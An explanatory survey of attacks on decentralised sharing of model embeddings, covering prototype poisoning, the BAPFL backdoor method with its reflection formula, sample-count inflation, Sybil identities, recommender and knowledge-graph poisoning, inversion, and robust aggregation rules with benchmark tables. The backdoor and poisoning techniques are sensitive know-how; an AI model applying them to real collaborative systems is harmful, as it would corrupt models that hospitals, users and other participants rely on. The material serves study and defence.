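# Poisoning, Sybil and inversion attacks on the decentralised sharing of model embeddings

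## What does it mean for models to share embeddings, and who could attack the exchange?

In collaborative learning, several parties train machine-learning models together while each keeps its own data. Hospitals, banks, phones and sensors often cannot pool their records because of the law, commercial interest or a weak network connection. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) uses the term for two families of systems. In federated learning, a central server collects what the participants compute, combines it and sends the result back. In decentralised learning, the participants, or peers, exchange what they compute directly with one another, without a server.

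Most such systems exchange model parameters, but some designs instead exchange embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model computes to represent inputs such as sentences or images. "Decentralised embedding sharing" refers to this family of designs, not to a single deployed standard. The designs differ in what happens to an embedding after it leaves its owner. Much of the evidence about them comes from systems with a server or from simulations.

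### Embeddings, gradients and updates

A toy model that predicts a patient's risk score from two measurements can show what models have to send each other. If the measurements are (2, 1), its first layer adds them and also subtracts the second from the first, which gives the embedding (3, 1). Its second layer multiplies these numbers by 0.5 and −0.5 and adds the results, so the predicted score is 1. If the correct score is 3, the prediction is 2 too low.

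The gradient is the list of slopes of the model's loss with respect to each weight. With half the squared error as the loss, the slopes for the second layer are (−6, −2). In the first layer, the slopes are (−2, −1) for the weights that produce the first embedding number and (2, 1) for the weights that produce the second. Training moves each weight against its slope, by a small multiple of that slope. With a multiple of 0.05, the second layer's weights change from (0.5, −0.5) to (0.8, −0.4). The first layer's weights change in the same way, and together these changes raise the score from 1 to 2.3. A model update is the gradient or the new weights, which a participant sends after one or more such steps.

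In this example the embedding has two numbers and the update has six. The gap is much larger in real networks, which is the first reason to prefer embeddings. In *FedProto*, Tan, Long and colleagues (2021) proposed sending only prototypes, where a prototype is the average embedding of one participant's examples of one class. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, each prototype has 50 numbers, while the model has 21,500 parameters. With 20 simulated participants and a server, each training round moved about 4,000 numbers, compared with 430,000 for whole-model averaging.

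Embeddings also let participants run different models. Weights can't be averaged across different architectures, as *CRAD* (2026) points out, because a weight in one network has no counterpart in another. *CRAD* has peers exchange class probabilities instead. Two different networks can produce embeddings of the same length, but the first number could stand for a sum in one model and a difference in the other. *FedTopo* (2026) describes the representation spaces of different models as "non-aligned" and shares relations between classes instead of the prototypes' coordinates. Tan and colleagues tested mixed architectures, but their digit networks differed only in having 18, 20 or 22 channels in some layers, so the result is weak evidence for averaging the vectors of models that have little in common.

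The remaining attraction of sharing embeddings is that participants do not transmit their raw data, but this does not establish how much a recipient can work out about those data from the vectors.

### Four arrangements

In the first arrangement, participants average their prototypes. Write $f_i$ for the embedding layers of contributor $i$'s model, $D_{i,j}$ for that contributor's examples of class $j$, and $n_{i,j}$ for their number. The local prototype is

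$$C_i^{(j)} = \frac{1}{n_{i,j}} \sum_{x \in D_{i,j}} f_i(x)$$

and the global prototype is the mean of the local ones, weighted by the number of examples behind each:

$$\bar{C}^{(j)} = \frac{\sum_i n_{i,j}\, C_i^{(j)}}{\sum_i n_{i,j}}$$

If one clinic has 30 cases of an illness with prototype (3, 1) and another has 10 cases with prototype (7, 5), the global prototype is (4, 2). *Breaking the Prototype Bias Loop* (2026) and *BAPFL* (Zeng, Lou and colleagues, 2025) both use this plain weighted mean. Tan and colleagues print a formula that also divides by the number of contributors, which, taken literally, would shrink the result to (2, 1).

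Each contributor then trains on a loss with two parts:

$$L_i = L_S + \lambda \sum_j d\big(C_i^{(j)}, \bar{C}^{(j)}\big)$$

Here $L_S$ is the ordinary classification error on local data, $d$ is a distance, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the global prototypes influence training. On one set of handwritten characters, Tan and colleagues found that accuracy rose sharply as $\lambda$ went from 0 to 1 and fell by about 6% at higher values. A trained model can label a new input by finding the prototype nearest to the input's embedding, so a false prototype can affect both training and later predictions. Some designs share both embeddings and parameters. In *PROTEAN* (2025), a system for detecting network intrusions, participants send a server their prototypes and the weights of their local models.

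Vertical federated learning joins embeddings end to end instead of averaging them. It suits parties that hold different facts about the same people. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that wants to predict risk with help from a maker of wearable devices and a health centre. The parties first match their records privately. For each client, the wearable firm and the health centre compute embeddings from their own data and send them to the insurer, whose model makes a prediction from the joined vectors. Only the insurer holds the labels, so it computes the error and sends each party the gradient with respect to that party's embedding, which the party uses to adjust its own layers. The same parties must take part again whenever the insurer wants a prediction. This arrangement is centralised by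 design, and *CausShield* (2026) calls the label holder the coordinating server. Real deployment "remains limited", according to *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (Wu, Qin and colleagues, 2025).

Pipeline training splits a single model across machines. Each machine holds a few consecutive layers, receives the activations (the intermediate vectors) of the layers before it, computes its own and passes them on. Gradients with respect to those activations travel back along the same route. The activations are embeddings in the broad sense. No step averages them across machines, so a corrupted vector goes directly into the next machine's computation. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) trained language models of up to 4 billion parameters this way with up to 176 workers, and ran one system on 128 geographically distributed instances. Their design still relies on trusted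 nodes between the stages to check the traffic, so trust is less decentralised than computation.

In a shared index, contributors store vectors together with the documents or images they represent, without jointly training a model. A user's query is also converted into a vector, and the index returns the stored items whose vectors are closest to it. The distances are meaningful only if everyone uses the same embedding model or compatible ones.

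### Gossip in place of the server

The prototype formulas don't require a server. If every peer sends its local prototypes and example counts to every other peer, each can compute the global prototypes itself. In a gossip protocol, a peer sends only to its neighbours, who blend what they receive into what they send next.

Repeated averaging quickly weakens a peer's contribution. In *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) consider a chain of five peers, each of which averages its own model with those of its immediate neighbours. By the time the fifth peer's contribution reaches the first, it has 1/54 of its original strength. They studied model weights, but the arithmetic would be the same for prototypes averaged in this way. A close neighbour therefore has far more influence than a distant peer. Many such protocols let participants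 choose their own neighbours, so an attacker can connect directly to a victim.

*ProFe* (Sánchez Sánchez, Martínez Beltrán and colleagues, 2024) comes close to decentralised sharing of embeddings. Each node trains a large "teacher" model and uses it to train a smaller "student". It then sends the student and its prototypes to the other nodes, at reduced numerical precision, and combines what it receives. In tests on three image datasets, this cut traffic by 41% to 49% compared with ordinary averaging of whole models, but increased training time by about 19% on the two harder datasets. Sending prototypes alone, as in FedProto, cut traffic by 91% to 98% in the same comparison, but accuracy dropped badly when the task was harder or the nodes held different classes. *ProFe* includes the student model to recover that accuracy, so it shares more than embeddings. All 20 nodes were connected to one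 another and ran on a single server, so the experiment did not test how prototypes spread through a sparse network.

Fernández-Piñeiro, Ferández-Veiga and colleagues (2024), in *Towards efficient compression and communication for prototype-based decentralized learning*, ran gossip between five Raspberry Pi computers on a Wi-Fi network. After each new sensor reading, a node decides at random whether to share its prototypes and, if so, picks a random subset of peers to receive them. It sends them only if they differ enough from what the recipient already has, and this filter cut traffic from megabytes to kilobytes per second. In an earlier version of the framework, described in *Decentralised and collaborative machine learning framework for IoT* (González-Soto, Díaz-Redondo and colleagues, 2023), the recipient learns from each incoming prototype as if it were a labelled example of its own.

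In these two systems, however, a "prototype" is a condensed data sample in the original units of measurement, not an average of neural-network embeddings, and one class can have several. When a node first encounters a class, its algorithm stores the sample itself as a prototype. A neighbour could thus receive something very close to a raw record without having to invert an embedding. The results show that gossip can carry small vectors between cheap devices, but not how well or how privately it would work for neural embeddings.

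### The attackers

Openness matters to security because each arrangement gives its participants something to look at and something to falsify.

| Arrangement | What participants can see | What a malicious one can submit |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged prototypes, with a server | The server sees each contributor's prototypes; contributors see the global ones | False prototypes and false example counts |
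| Averaged prototypes, by gossip | Each peer sees its neighbours' own prototypes | The same, and possibly a different version for each neighbour |
| Joined embeddings | The label holder sees all embeddings; each other party sees the gradients for its own | False embeddings, in training and in use |
| Layers on different machines | Each machine sees activations from one side and gradients from the other | False activations or gradients |
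| Shared index | Users see the items returned, and in some designs the vectors | False vectors and the content attached to them |

An honest-but-curious participant follows the protocol but studies what it receives. It submits nothing false, so checks on submitted vectors will not reveal it. Removing the server lets every peer see some of what the server would have seen, because neighbours receive one another's contributions before averaging obscures them. Pasquini and colleagues conclude from experiments with model updates that a malicious peer can become as powerful as the server in federated learning.

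A poisoner submits false data or vectors. Some poisoners only want to spoil the training, a threat Dolatabadi and colleagues study. Others want a backdoor, a hidden rule that produces the attacker's chosen output when a trigger pattern is present and leaves other outputs unchanged. Zeng and colleagues study a backdoor attacker who controls several contributors and sees the global prototypes, but cannot interfere with the server or the honest participants.

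Researchers choose what to assume the attacker knows in advance, and that choice can affect their results. Zeng and colleagues allow for an attacker that knows which classes the honest contributors hold. Zhao and colleagues object to similar assumptions in vertical federated learning, where a party that supplies embeddings may not even know how many classes there are.

Either sort of attacker may also be a Sybil attacker, posing as several contributors at once. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) explains that this helps the attacker because aggregation rules weight participants by their number or by the sample sizes they declare. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) lists curious aggregators, poisoners and Sybil attackers as separate classes of adversary. This makes it easier to design defences, but one party could play all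 three roles.

The toy model shows two ways an attacker can recover private data. Embedding inversion starts from the vector (3, 1). Anyone who knows that the first layer adds and subtracts can solve for the patient's measurements and get exactly (2, 1). An attacker without that knowledge, or a good imitation of the layer, can't tell which of countless possible inputs produced the vector. Gradient inversion starts from the slopes. Those of the first layer were (−2, −1) and (2, 1). The second is the patient's record, and the first is the same record with its signs reversed. Data can rarely be read off a real network this directly, so attackers usually have to search for inputs that would reproduce the observed gradient. According to Pasquini and colleagues, the quality of the result depends most on the number of trainable parameters and the number of examples processed together.

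A system that sends only embeddings may expose no gradients, in which case results on gradient inversion do not apply to it. Pure prototype sharing works this way, but participants in *ProFe* and *PROTEAN* also send model weights. In vertical federated learning, the label holder returns a gradient with respect to the embedding, not the weights. In the toy model, this gradient would be (−1, 1), the error multiplied by the second layer's weights. It contains no copy of the measurements, but it carries information about the label, which several of the attacks that Zhao and colleagues review extract.

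Tan and colleagues argue that prototypes inherently protect privacy because averaging is irreversible and an attacker without access to the local models cannot reconstruct the data. They ran no attack to test either claim. Under their formula, when a contributor has only one example of a class, the prototype is that example's embedding, so averaging provides no protection. Designers can add secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the contributions, or differential privacy, which uses noise to limit the effect of any one person's data, but the basic prototype exchange includes neither.

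## How can one contributor's false embeddings corrupt everyone's average?

The weighted mean that combines prototypes puts no limit on what a single contributor can do to the result.

### What it takes to move a mean

Suppose that $n$ contributors with equal weight send the vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, whose mean is $\bar v$. An attacker controls $f$ of these contributors and wants to move the mean by some vector $d$. It adds $(n/f)\,d$ to each vector that it would otherwise have sent honestly:

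$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i + f\cdot\frac{n}{f}\,d\right) = \bar v + d$$

With 20 contributors, a lone attacker can move the mean by $d$ by adding $20d$ to its own vector. The mean moves by exactly $d$ whatever the honest contributors send, so the attacker does not need to see their vectors. To put the mean at a particular point, it must know roughly where the mean would otherwise have been, and the previous round's global prototype estimates this well. Two attackers working together need to add only $10d$ each.

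The formula doesn't limit the size of $d$, so one contributor can push the mean arbitrarily far. The smallest share of false inputs that can do this, called the breakdown point, is $1/n$. Blanchard and colleagues proved the equivalent result for averaged gradients in 2017.

A vector displaced by $20d$ may be easy to spot, so a careful attacker would send small displacements over many rounds instead. The server computes a fresh mean each round, but the effect persists because the honest models train towards the shifted prototype and then submit prototypes that have also moved. Their local classification loss resists this drift, so we can't calculate its size from the formula for the mean alone.

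A contributor can also gain influence by overstating its sample count. In the earlier example of two clinics, the global prototype moves from (4, 2) to (6, 4) if the clinic with 10 cases claims 90. The clinic's vector is genuine, so a check on vectors would find nothing wrong, and the server cannot count records that never leave the clinic.

Overstating the example count can, by itself, only pull the mean towards the contributor's own vector, but it also lets an attacker shift the mean with a smaller change to that vector. A contributor with a share $w$ of the total weight has to add $d/w$ to its vector to move the mean by $d$. If 20 contributors hold 100 examples each, $w$ is 5% and the change must be 20 times the desired shift. If one of them claims 1,900 examples instead, it gets half of the total weight and the change need only be twice the shift.

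The same arithmetic applies without a server, but $n$ is now the number of vectors that one peer averages. A peer with four neighbours averages five vectors, including its own, so one malicious neighbour needs to add only $5d$. Its effect is weaker on more distant peers, as in the earlier chain of five.

### Poisoned data and false vectors

An attacker can also poison the data and let an unmodified program compute the embeddings. Someone who can add mislabelled scans to a hospital's archive but cannot change the hospital's software has only this option. It is weaker than submitting false vectors directly, because the attacker can produce only vectors that the network would compute from some input. For instance, many networks have an embedding layer that never outputs negative numbers, so an attacker who poisons the data cannot produce a negative coordinate, though one who submits vectors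 directly can.

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, studied attacks on gradients rather than embeddings. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker recalculate its contribution at every training step. When the attacker submitted gradients directly and the system averaged them, malicious contributions making up 1% of the total were enough to reduce accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing.

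For the data attack, they searched for images whose gradients came as close as possible to the malicious ones. Each image has 3,072 adjustable numbers, far fewer than a typical network has parameters, so an exact match may not exist. The results depended heavily on the training method. With plain gradient descent, poisoning 1% of the images made training collapse in three of four runs. With Adam, a common method that rescales each step, poisoning 1% lowered the best accuracy only from 67.1% to about 66%, and even poisoning 20% left it above 61%.

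These experiments simulated a central aggregator and assumed that the attacker knew the model's current weights. They did not involve embeddings, so the percentages do not carry over to prototype sharing. The reason for the gap still applies, because in both cases real inputs can produce only some of the vectors an attacker could send.

### Why ordinary backdoors do badly against prototypes

A backdoor is harder to notice than a wrecked model. Zeng and colleagues tested whether the usual method of planting one works when contributors share only prototypes. In that method, malicious contributors train on a mix of normal images and images that carry a trigger and a false label, then submit whatever their models produce.

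The attack success rate is the share of trigger-carrying inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this rate stayed above 80% when contributors shared model weights but was only about 10% to 20% when they shared prototypes.

Zeng and colleagues give two reasons. The network has a feature extractor, which computes the embedding, and a classifier, which turns the embedding into a label. Shared weights overwrite both parts, so they also copy the link between trigger and label. A prototype affects an honest contributor's training only through the loss term that pulls embeddings towards it. This can distort the feature extractor, but the contributor still trains the classifier on its own clean data.

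The other obstacle is that contributors hold different classes. A clinic that has never seen an illness has no reason to predict it, so a backdoor that points to that illness has nothing to activate. When Zeng and colleagues tested this by giving every contributor some examples of the target class, the attack succeeded more often at every proportion of attackers they tried.

The classifier offers no protection in systems that label inputs by the nearest global prototype. Zeng and colleagues assume such labelling in their theoretical analysis, but their explanation of why ordinary backdoors fail relies on a separate classifier.

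### How BAPFL gets round the obstacle

Zeng and colleagues' own attack, BAPFL, moves the honest prototypes away from the embeddings of trigger-carrying inputs and adjusts the triggers so that those embeddings fall near the target class.

Take the digit 3 as an example. Suppose its global prototype is (4, 0) and that images of a 3 with a trigger have an average embedding of (3, 2). BAPFL treats the global prototype as a line from the origin and reflects the trigger embedding across that line, which gives (3, −2). In general, if $\bar P$ is the global prototype and $P_{tr}$ the average trigger embedding, the malicious contributor submits

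$$P^{*} = 2\,\frac{\bar P \cdot P_{tr}}{\bar P \cdot \bar P}\,\bar P - P_{tr}$$

If this false prototype has 10% of the weight and the honest ones are all at (4, 0), the new global prototype is (3.9, −0.2). Its distance from the trigger embedding grows from 2.24 to 2.38. The honest contributors then pull their own embeddings of the digit 3 towards the new position. Over many rounds, the embeddings of images carrying the trigger become less and less like those of an ordinary 3.

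The reflection does not always increase this distance, although Zeng and colleagues state as a theorem that it does. If the trigger embedding is at (2, 1), its reflection is (2, −1), and the distance falls from 2.24 to 2.11 in the same calculation. The reflection increases the distance when the trigger embedding lies mostly to the side of the global prototype, and can reduce it when the two differ mostly in length. The evidence for BAPFL therefore comes from the experiments.

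The false prototypes make a 3 that carries the trigger harder to recognise as a 3, but they do not make the victim's model classify it as a 6. To cause that misclassification, the attacker trains a separate trigger for each target class. Each trigger is a pattern with a mask that sets where the pattern covers the image. The attacker trains it to be faint, to make the attacker's own model assign the image to the target class, and to bring the image's embedding close to that class's global prototype. Having a trigger for every class also solves the problem of missing classes, because the attacker can use one that targets a class the victim's model has learned.

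### What the experiments found

Zeng and colleagues ran their main tests on FedProto with a server, 20 contributors and 200 training rounds, and averaged the results over 10 repetitions. Each contributor held about five of the ten classes, with around 100 examples of each. The table gives attack success rates when two of the 20 contributors (10%) are malicious. It compares them with the distributed backdoor, an earlier method that splits a trigger into fragments among the attackers. FEMNIST is another set of handwritten characters.

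| Dataset | Distributed backdoor | With false prototypes added | BAPFL, with tuned triggers as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 38.5% | 62.2% | 87.1% |
| FEMNIST | 11.7% | 60.3% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.3% | 45.6% | 77.4% |

Accuracy on normal images was slightly higher under BAPFL than under the distributed backdoor on MNIST and FEMNIST, but lower on CIFAR-10 (62.4% compared with 66.0%). Increasing the malicious share from 10% to 40%, or from two attackers to eight, raised BAPFL's success rate by only two to five percentage points. Making the pull of the global prototypes up to five times stronger changed the success rate little.

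The middle column is the best evidence that false embeddings matter. Adding them to the distributed backdoor raised its success by 24 to 49 points. However, Zeng and colleagues' ablation did not include tuned triggers with honest prototypes. An attacker can often fool an image classifier with a carefully optimised pattern without interfering in its training. Some of BAPFL's success could come from that effect, and the experiment does not show how much.

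The exact form of the reflection seems to matter less. Reversing the sign of the trigger embedding gave 87.1% on MNIST, the same as BAPFL's reflection, and about four points less than BAPFL's on the other two datasets. Zeng and colleagues consider the reversed vectors easier to detect but do not report how often a detector would catch either kind.

They also tried BAPFL on FedPD, a prototype-based system designed to resist backdoors, which compares prototypes by cosine similarity, a measure of the angle between two vectors. On MNIST, the attack still succeeded 65.1% of the time with 10% of the contributors malicious and 79.4% with 40%. At the lower share, the defence reduced the attack's success rate by 22 percentage points, but most triggers still worked.

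An angle check has trouble catching a reflected vector, probably because the vector makes the same angle with the global prototype as the trigger embedding does. The two also have the same length. In the example, the false prototype (3, −2) has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the global one. If honest contributors' prototypes vary by a similar amount because their data differ, a threshold strict enough to exclude the attacker would also exclude some of them. Medians and other robust rules, covered in the next section, have the same difficulty telling unusual data from an attack.

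All of this evidence comes from small image classifiers with a few layers, and the main tests gave every contributor the same architecture. A trigger tuned on the attacker's model might transfer less well to a model with a different architecture. The attacker must also place the trigger on inputs that the victim's model later processes, which can require a separate kind of access.

BAPFL assumes that the attacker knows about honest contributors' classes. The attacker can learn part of this from the server, which sends out a global prototype for every class that anyone has. But the prototypes don't show which contributor holds which class, and the attacker needs to know this to choose a trigger for a particular victim.

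Zeng and colleagues did not test peers without a server, so whether such a network would be more or less vulnerable is an open question. A malicious neighbour would have more weight in a small neighbourhood and would see its victims' individual prototypes, including which classes they cover. But it would have no single global prototype to aim at, and its influence would fade with distance.

### Shared tables of items and facts

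Some systems share a table of embeddings with one row for each film, product or named entity. In a federated recommender, each device keeps its user's vector private, and all devices help train the shared item vectors. The simplest recommenders score an item by multiplying the user's vector by the item's, number by number, and adding the results. They then show the user the items with the highest scores. An attacker who changes one item's row can therefore change the recommendations everyone sees.

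Rows are easier to poison than prototypes because few honest users may contribute to a given row. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations*, give a formula for this. If $a$ is the share of users who are malicious and $p_j$ is the probability that an honest user trains on item $j$, the attacker's expected share of the updates to that item is

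$$\frac{a}{(1-a)\,p_j + a}$$

If an attacker controls 5% of users, those users send 5% of the updates to an item that everyone trains on, but 84% of the updates to an item that only 1% of honest users train on. In the basic system, the server sums the updates without dividing by their number, so honest users who train on other items don't dilute a false update.

Zhang and colleagues' attack needs no inside knowledge. The malicious accounts watch the public table for a few rounds to identify popular items, whose rows change most because they receive more updates. In the stronger of two versions, the accounts use these items' vectors as stand-ins for the private user vectors, because training tends to move the two closer together. They then submit updates that raise the target item's score for the stand-ins.

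With 5% of users malicious, the target reached the top ten recommendations of 93% of eligible honest users on MovieLens-100K, a set of film ratings. The figure was 98% on the larger MovieLens-1M and 72% on a set of Amazon music purchases. Without an attack, the figure was at most 0.23%. When a small neural network computed the scores, the attack raised it to 100% on all three datasets, and the quality of the other recommendations barely changed.

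*Spattack* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) narrows the target to a chosen group, such as people who have bought medicines and walking sticks. The attacker creates two sets of imitation users, one that likes those items and one that likes random items, and pushes the two sets apart. It then moves the promoted item towards the first set and away from the second. In tests on MovieLens-1M with 0.1% of users malicious (about six accounts), the promoted item entered the top five for every user in the target group and for 3.8% of the others. The attack also reached the whole target group on MovieLens-100K and on a set of video-game purchases, with 0.2% of users malicious. It was less selective in longer lists. On the game data, 58% of the other users had the item in their top ten.

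Malicious accounts can corrupt a film's embedding even when honest users outnumber them. An average user of MovieLens-1M has rated 166 of 3,706 films. If each user also trains on as many unrated films picked at random, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a film that nobody has rated still appears in about 5% of honest training sets. Six malicious accounts would then send only about 2% of the updates to that film. They still succeed because their updates are designed to push in one direction, and neither a sum nor a mean limits the effect of a few such updates. A median blocked the attack on both film datasets, though Yan and colleagues report that it stopped helping once 1% of users were malicious.

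Knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, such as "Paris, capital of, France", are a similar target. TransE, a widely used method, learns vectors so that the first entity's vector plus the relation's vector is close to the second entity's. If Paris is at (1, 2) and "capital of" is (3, 0), France should be near (4, 2). An attacker who moves the shared vector for Lyon to (1, 2) makes Lyon look like the capital too.

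*Poisoning Attack on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses this weakness against a chosen participant. The attacker first infers which relations the victim's private graph contains. This is plausible because shared entity embeddings can reveal whether two entities are linked in someone's data, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out. The attacker then trains a copy of the model on false facts and gradually feeds the resulting vectors into the average. With TransE on WN18RR, a graph of relations between words, the victim accepted the false facts in 100% of cases, and performance on its original task hardly changed. The example commands in Zhou and colleagues' published code set up only three participants, each with about a third of the weight in a plain average. A result at that scale would be weak evidence about a network of hundreds.

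The recommender and knowledge-graph attacks described so far all go through a central aggregator. *Poisoning Decentralized Collaborative Recommender System and Its Countermeasures* (2024) examines a system closer to a peer network. Users send the gradients of their item embeddings directly to neighbours, although a server still assigns those neighbours by comparing item tables. The attacker uses the gradients it receives to imitate its neighbours' tastes, adjusts its item vectors until the promoted item ranks highly for the imitated user, and sends back the resulting gradients. Because the server reassigns neighbours during training, the malicious accounts can reach users with many different tastes. If peers chose their own neighbours, an attacker would not have to wait for this reassignment.

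## Can robust averaging keep false embeddings out?

A robust aggregation rule replaces the mean with a calculation that a few extreme vectors cannot shift far. Researchers developed most of these rules for gradients and model updates sent to a server, and they call a contributor that may send anything "Byzantine". The arithmetic works for any vectors of the same dimension, so a designer could replace the weighted mean of prototypes with any of these rules. However, they all compare individual vectors, which conflicts with encryption that reveals only the sum.

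### Five rules and seven numbers

Suppose seven contributors each send one number. Five are honest and send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, while two attackers each send 9. The mean of the honest contributors' numbers is 1.0, but the mean of all seven is about 3.29.

The coordinate-wise median sorts the values and takes the middle one, here 1.0. It needs no estimate of the number of attackers, as long as they are a minority. For embeddings, it does this separately for each coordinate, so it can produce a vector unlike any that the contributors sent. The median of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), for instance, is (0, 0, 0).

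The trimmed mean discards the $q$ largest and $q$ smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. With $q = 2$, it averages 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 to get 1.03. The designer has to choose a $q$ at least as large as the number of attackers, because with $q = 1$, one of the 9s is still included and the result is 2.62.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. For single numbers it is the ordinary median, so the result is again 1.0. For longer vectors it doesn't depend on the choice of axes, because it uses distances between whole vectors instead of separate coordinates. A distant vector has no more influence on it than a near one. It also works as long as attackers are a minority, but computing it takes repeated approximation.

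Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, selects one of the submitted vectors. It scores each vector by summing the squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, where $n$ is the number of contributors and $f$ the assumed number of attackers, and returns the vector with the lowest score. Suppose seven contributors submit the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 9 and 9, and two are assumed to be attackers, so each score uses three neighbours. Each 1.0 scores 0.01, the values 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.03, and each 9 scores more than 126, so Krum returns 1.0.

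This version of Krum needs more than a bare honest majority. If three of the seven contributors were attackers, the score would count only two neighbours, so each attacker's 9 would match the other two exactly and get a perfect score of zero. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, use a version that counts one more neighbour, which removes this weakness.

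Centred clipping starts from a reference vector $v$, usually the previous round's result, and limits how far each contribution can pull away from it:

$$v' = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (v_i - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert v_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

With a reference of 1.0 and a radius $\tau$ of 0.5, each 9 counts as 1.5 and the first step gives 1.14. Repeating the step brings the result to 1.2. The rule needs a suitable radius instead of a count of attackers, but the false values always keep some influence.

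### The breakdown point

A rule's breakdown point is the smallest share of false inputs that can push its result arbitrarily far. For these seven values, it is one seventh for the mean, three sevenths for the trimmed mean with $q = 2$, and four sevenths for the median. The median's breakdown point approaches one half as the number of contributors grows.

No rule that treats contributors alike can withstand attackers who make up half of them. Suppose five of ten contributors send 1 and the other five send 1,000. If the first five are honest, the right answer is 1, and if the others are honest, it is 1,000. The rule receives the same ten numbers in both cases and must return the same result, so it is wrong by at least 499.5 in one of them. Replacing 1,000 with a larger number makes the error as large as the attackers like. Only outside information can tell the two cases apart, such as a contributor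 known to be honest or clean data on which the server can test each submission.

A high breakdown point rules out unlimited damage but says nothing about moderate damage. A finer guarantee compares the error of a rule's result $R$ with the spread of the honest vectors. If $G$ is the set of honest contributors and $\bar v$ their mean, it requires

$$\lVert R - \bar v\rVert^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G}\lVert v_i - \bar v\rVert^2$$

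The squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the variance among honest contributions. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that $\kappa$ cannot be smaller than $f/(n-2f)$. With 20 contributors, the smallest possible $\kappa$ is 0.125 for two attackers, 0.75 for six and 4.5 for nine. The possible error therefore grows well before attackers make up half of the contributors, and it is larger when honest contributors differ more.

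### Unusual honesty and ordinary lies

Two clinics that treat a rare form of an illness might honestly send the two 9s in the example. The median would still discard them, because nothing in the seven numbers distinguishes honest 9s from an attacker's.

Removing an attacker's values can also remove honest ones. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for testing robust rules, gives an example with three honest vectors, (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9). An attacker sends their mean with the signs reversed, (−4, −5, −6). The trimmed mean drops the smallest and largest numbers in each position, which removes the attacker's numbers but also the largest honest ones. It returns (2.5, 3.5, 4.5), whereas the honest mean is (4, 5, 6). Plain averaging of all four vectors would have given (2, 2.5, 3), so in this example trimming removes at most half of the error in any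 position.

A false vector inside the honest spread is harder still to exclude. If the honest values were 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8, two attackers sending 1.8 would move the median from 1.0 to 1.4 without sending a value outside the honest range. In the "A Little Is Enough" attack, each attacker sends the honest mean, shifted in every coordinate by a small multiple of the honest standard deviation. The spread of honest values also makes BAPFL's reflected prototypes harder to exclude.

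In prototype sharing, attackers can supply a larger share of the prototypes for a class than their share of participants, because honest contributors send prototypes only for the classes they hold. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, each of the 20 contributors held about half of the classes. If six of the 20 (30%) were attackers and each submitted a prototype for every class, they would supply six of about 13 prototypes for a typical class, or 46%. Eight such attackers would outnumber the honest contributors to a typical class. The breakdown point therefore applies to the attackers' share of the prototypes for each class, not their share of all participants.

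One remedy is to reduce the spread among honest vectors before applying a robust rule. Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each vector with the average of its $n - f$ nearest vectors, including itself. Bucketing averages small random groups and passes the group averages to the rule. Bucketing in pairs can halve the breakdown point, because one attacker contaminates a whole pair. In *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran tests with 20 contributors. The rules they tested tolerated at least six attackers without bucketing but failed above four with it. Nearest-neighbour mixing helped when the data differed moderately, but the rules still failed when more than 80% of the data were sorted by class.

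Even a filter that removes every attacker may leave some classes poorly represented among the remaining contributors. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, therefore learn a weight for each contributor. The server tests an update by having the contributors measure its performance on their data, then adjusts the weights, setting some to zero. This takes two exchanges per round and requires a common model that every contributor can evaluate, which a system that shares only prototypes doesn't have.

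### Two recent rules, tested on gradients

ProDiGy (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025, *PRODIGY*) is designed for a server that collects gradients. It favours vectors that are close to many others but not suspiciously close to a few. It gives each contributor two scores and multiplies them. The proximity score is high when the contributor's vector is near most of the others, but it ignores the $f - 1$ nearest, which could come from accomplices, and the $f$ farthest. The dissimilarity score is the standard deviation of the vector and its $f - 1$ nearest neighbours, divided by the length of their mean. Attackers who all send the same vector get a dissimilarity score of zero. The server discards the $f$ vectors with the lowest combined scores and averages the rest, weighted by score. Defences against Sybil identities also treat close similarity as a warning sign.

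The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10 when three of ten contributors are malicious and the classes are very unevenly distributed. Random guessing scores 10%. Contributors took ten local training steps per round and smoothed their updates over time. Ergisi and colleagues strengthened each of the five older rules with nearest-neighbour mixing. In the sign-flip attack, each attacker sends its own honest update with the signs reversed.

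| Rule | No attack | A Little Is Enough | Sign flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 69.9% | 23.6% | 64.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 76.9% | 15.9% | 58.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 77.0% | 11.3% | 59.2% |
| Geometric median | 76.7% | 12.1% | 51.3% |
| Krum | 70.1% | 18.8% | 39.6% |
| Centred clipping | 76.5% | 25.5% | 61.9% |
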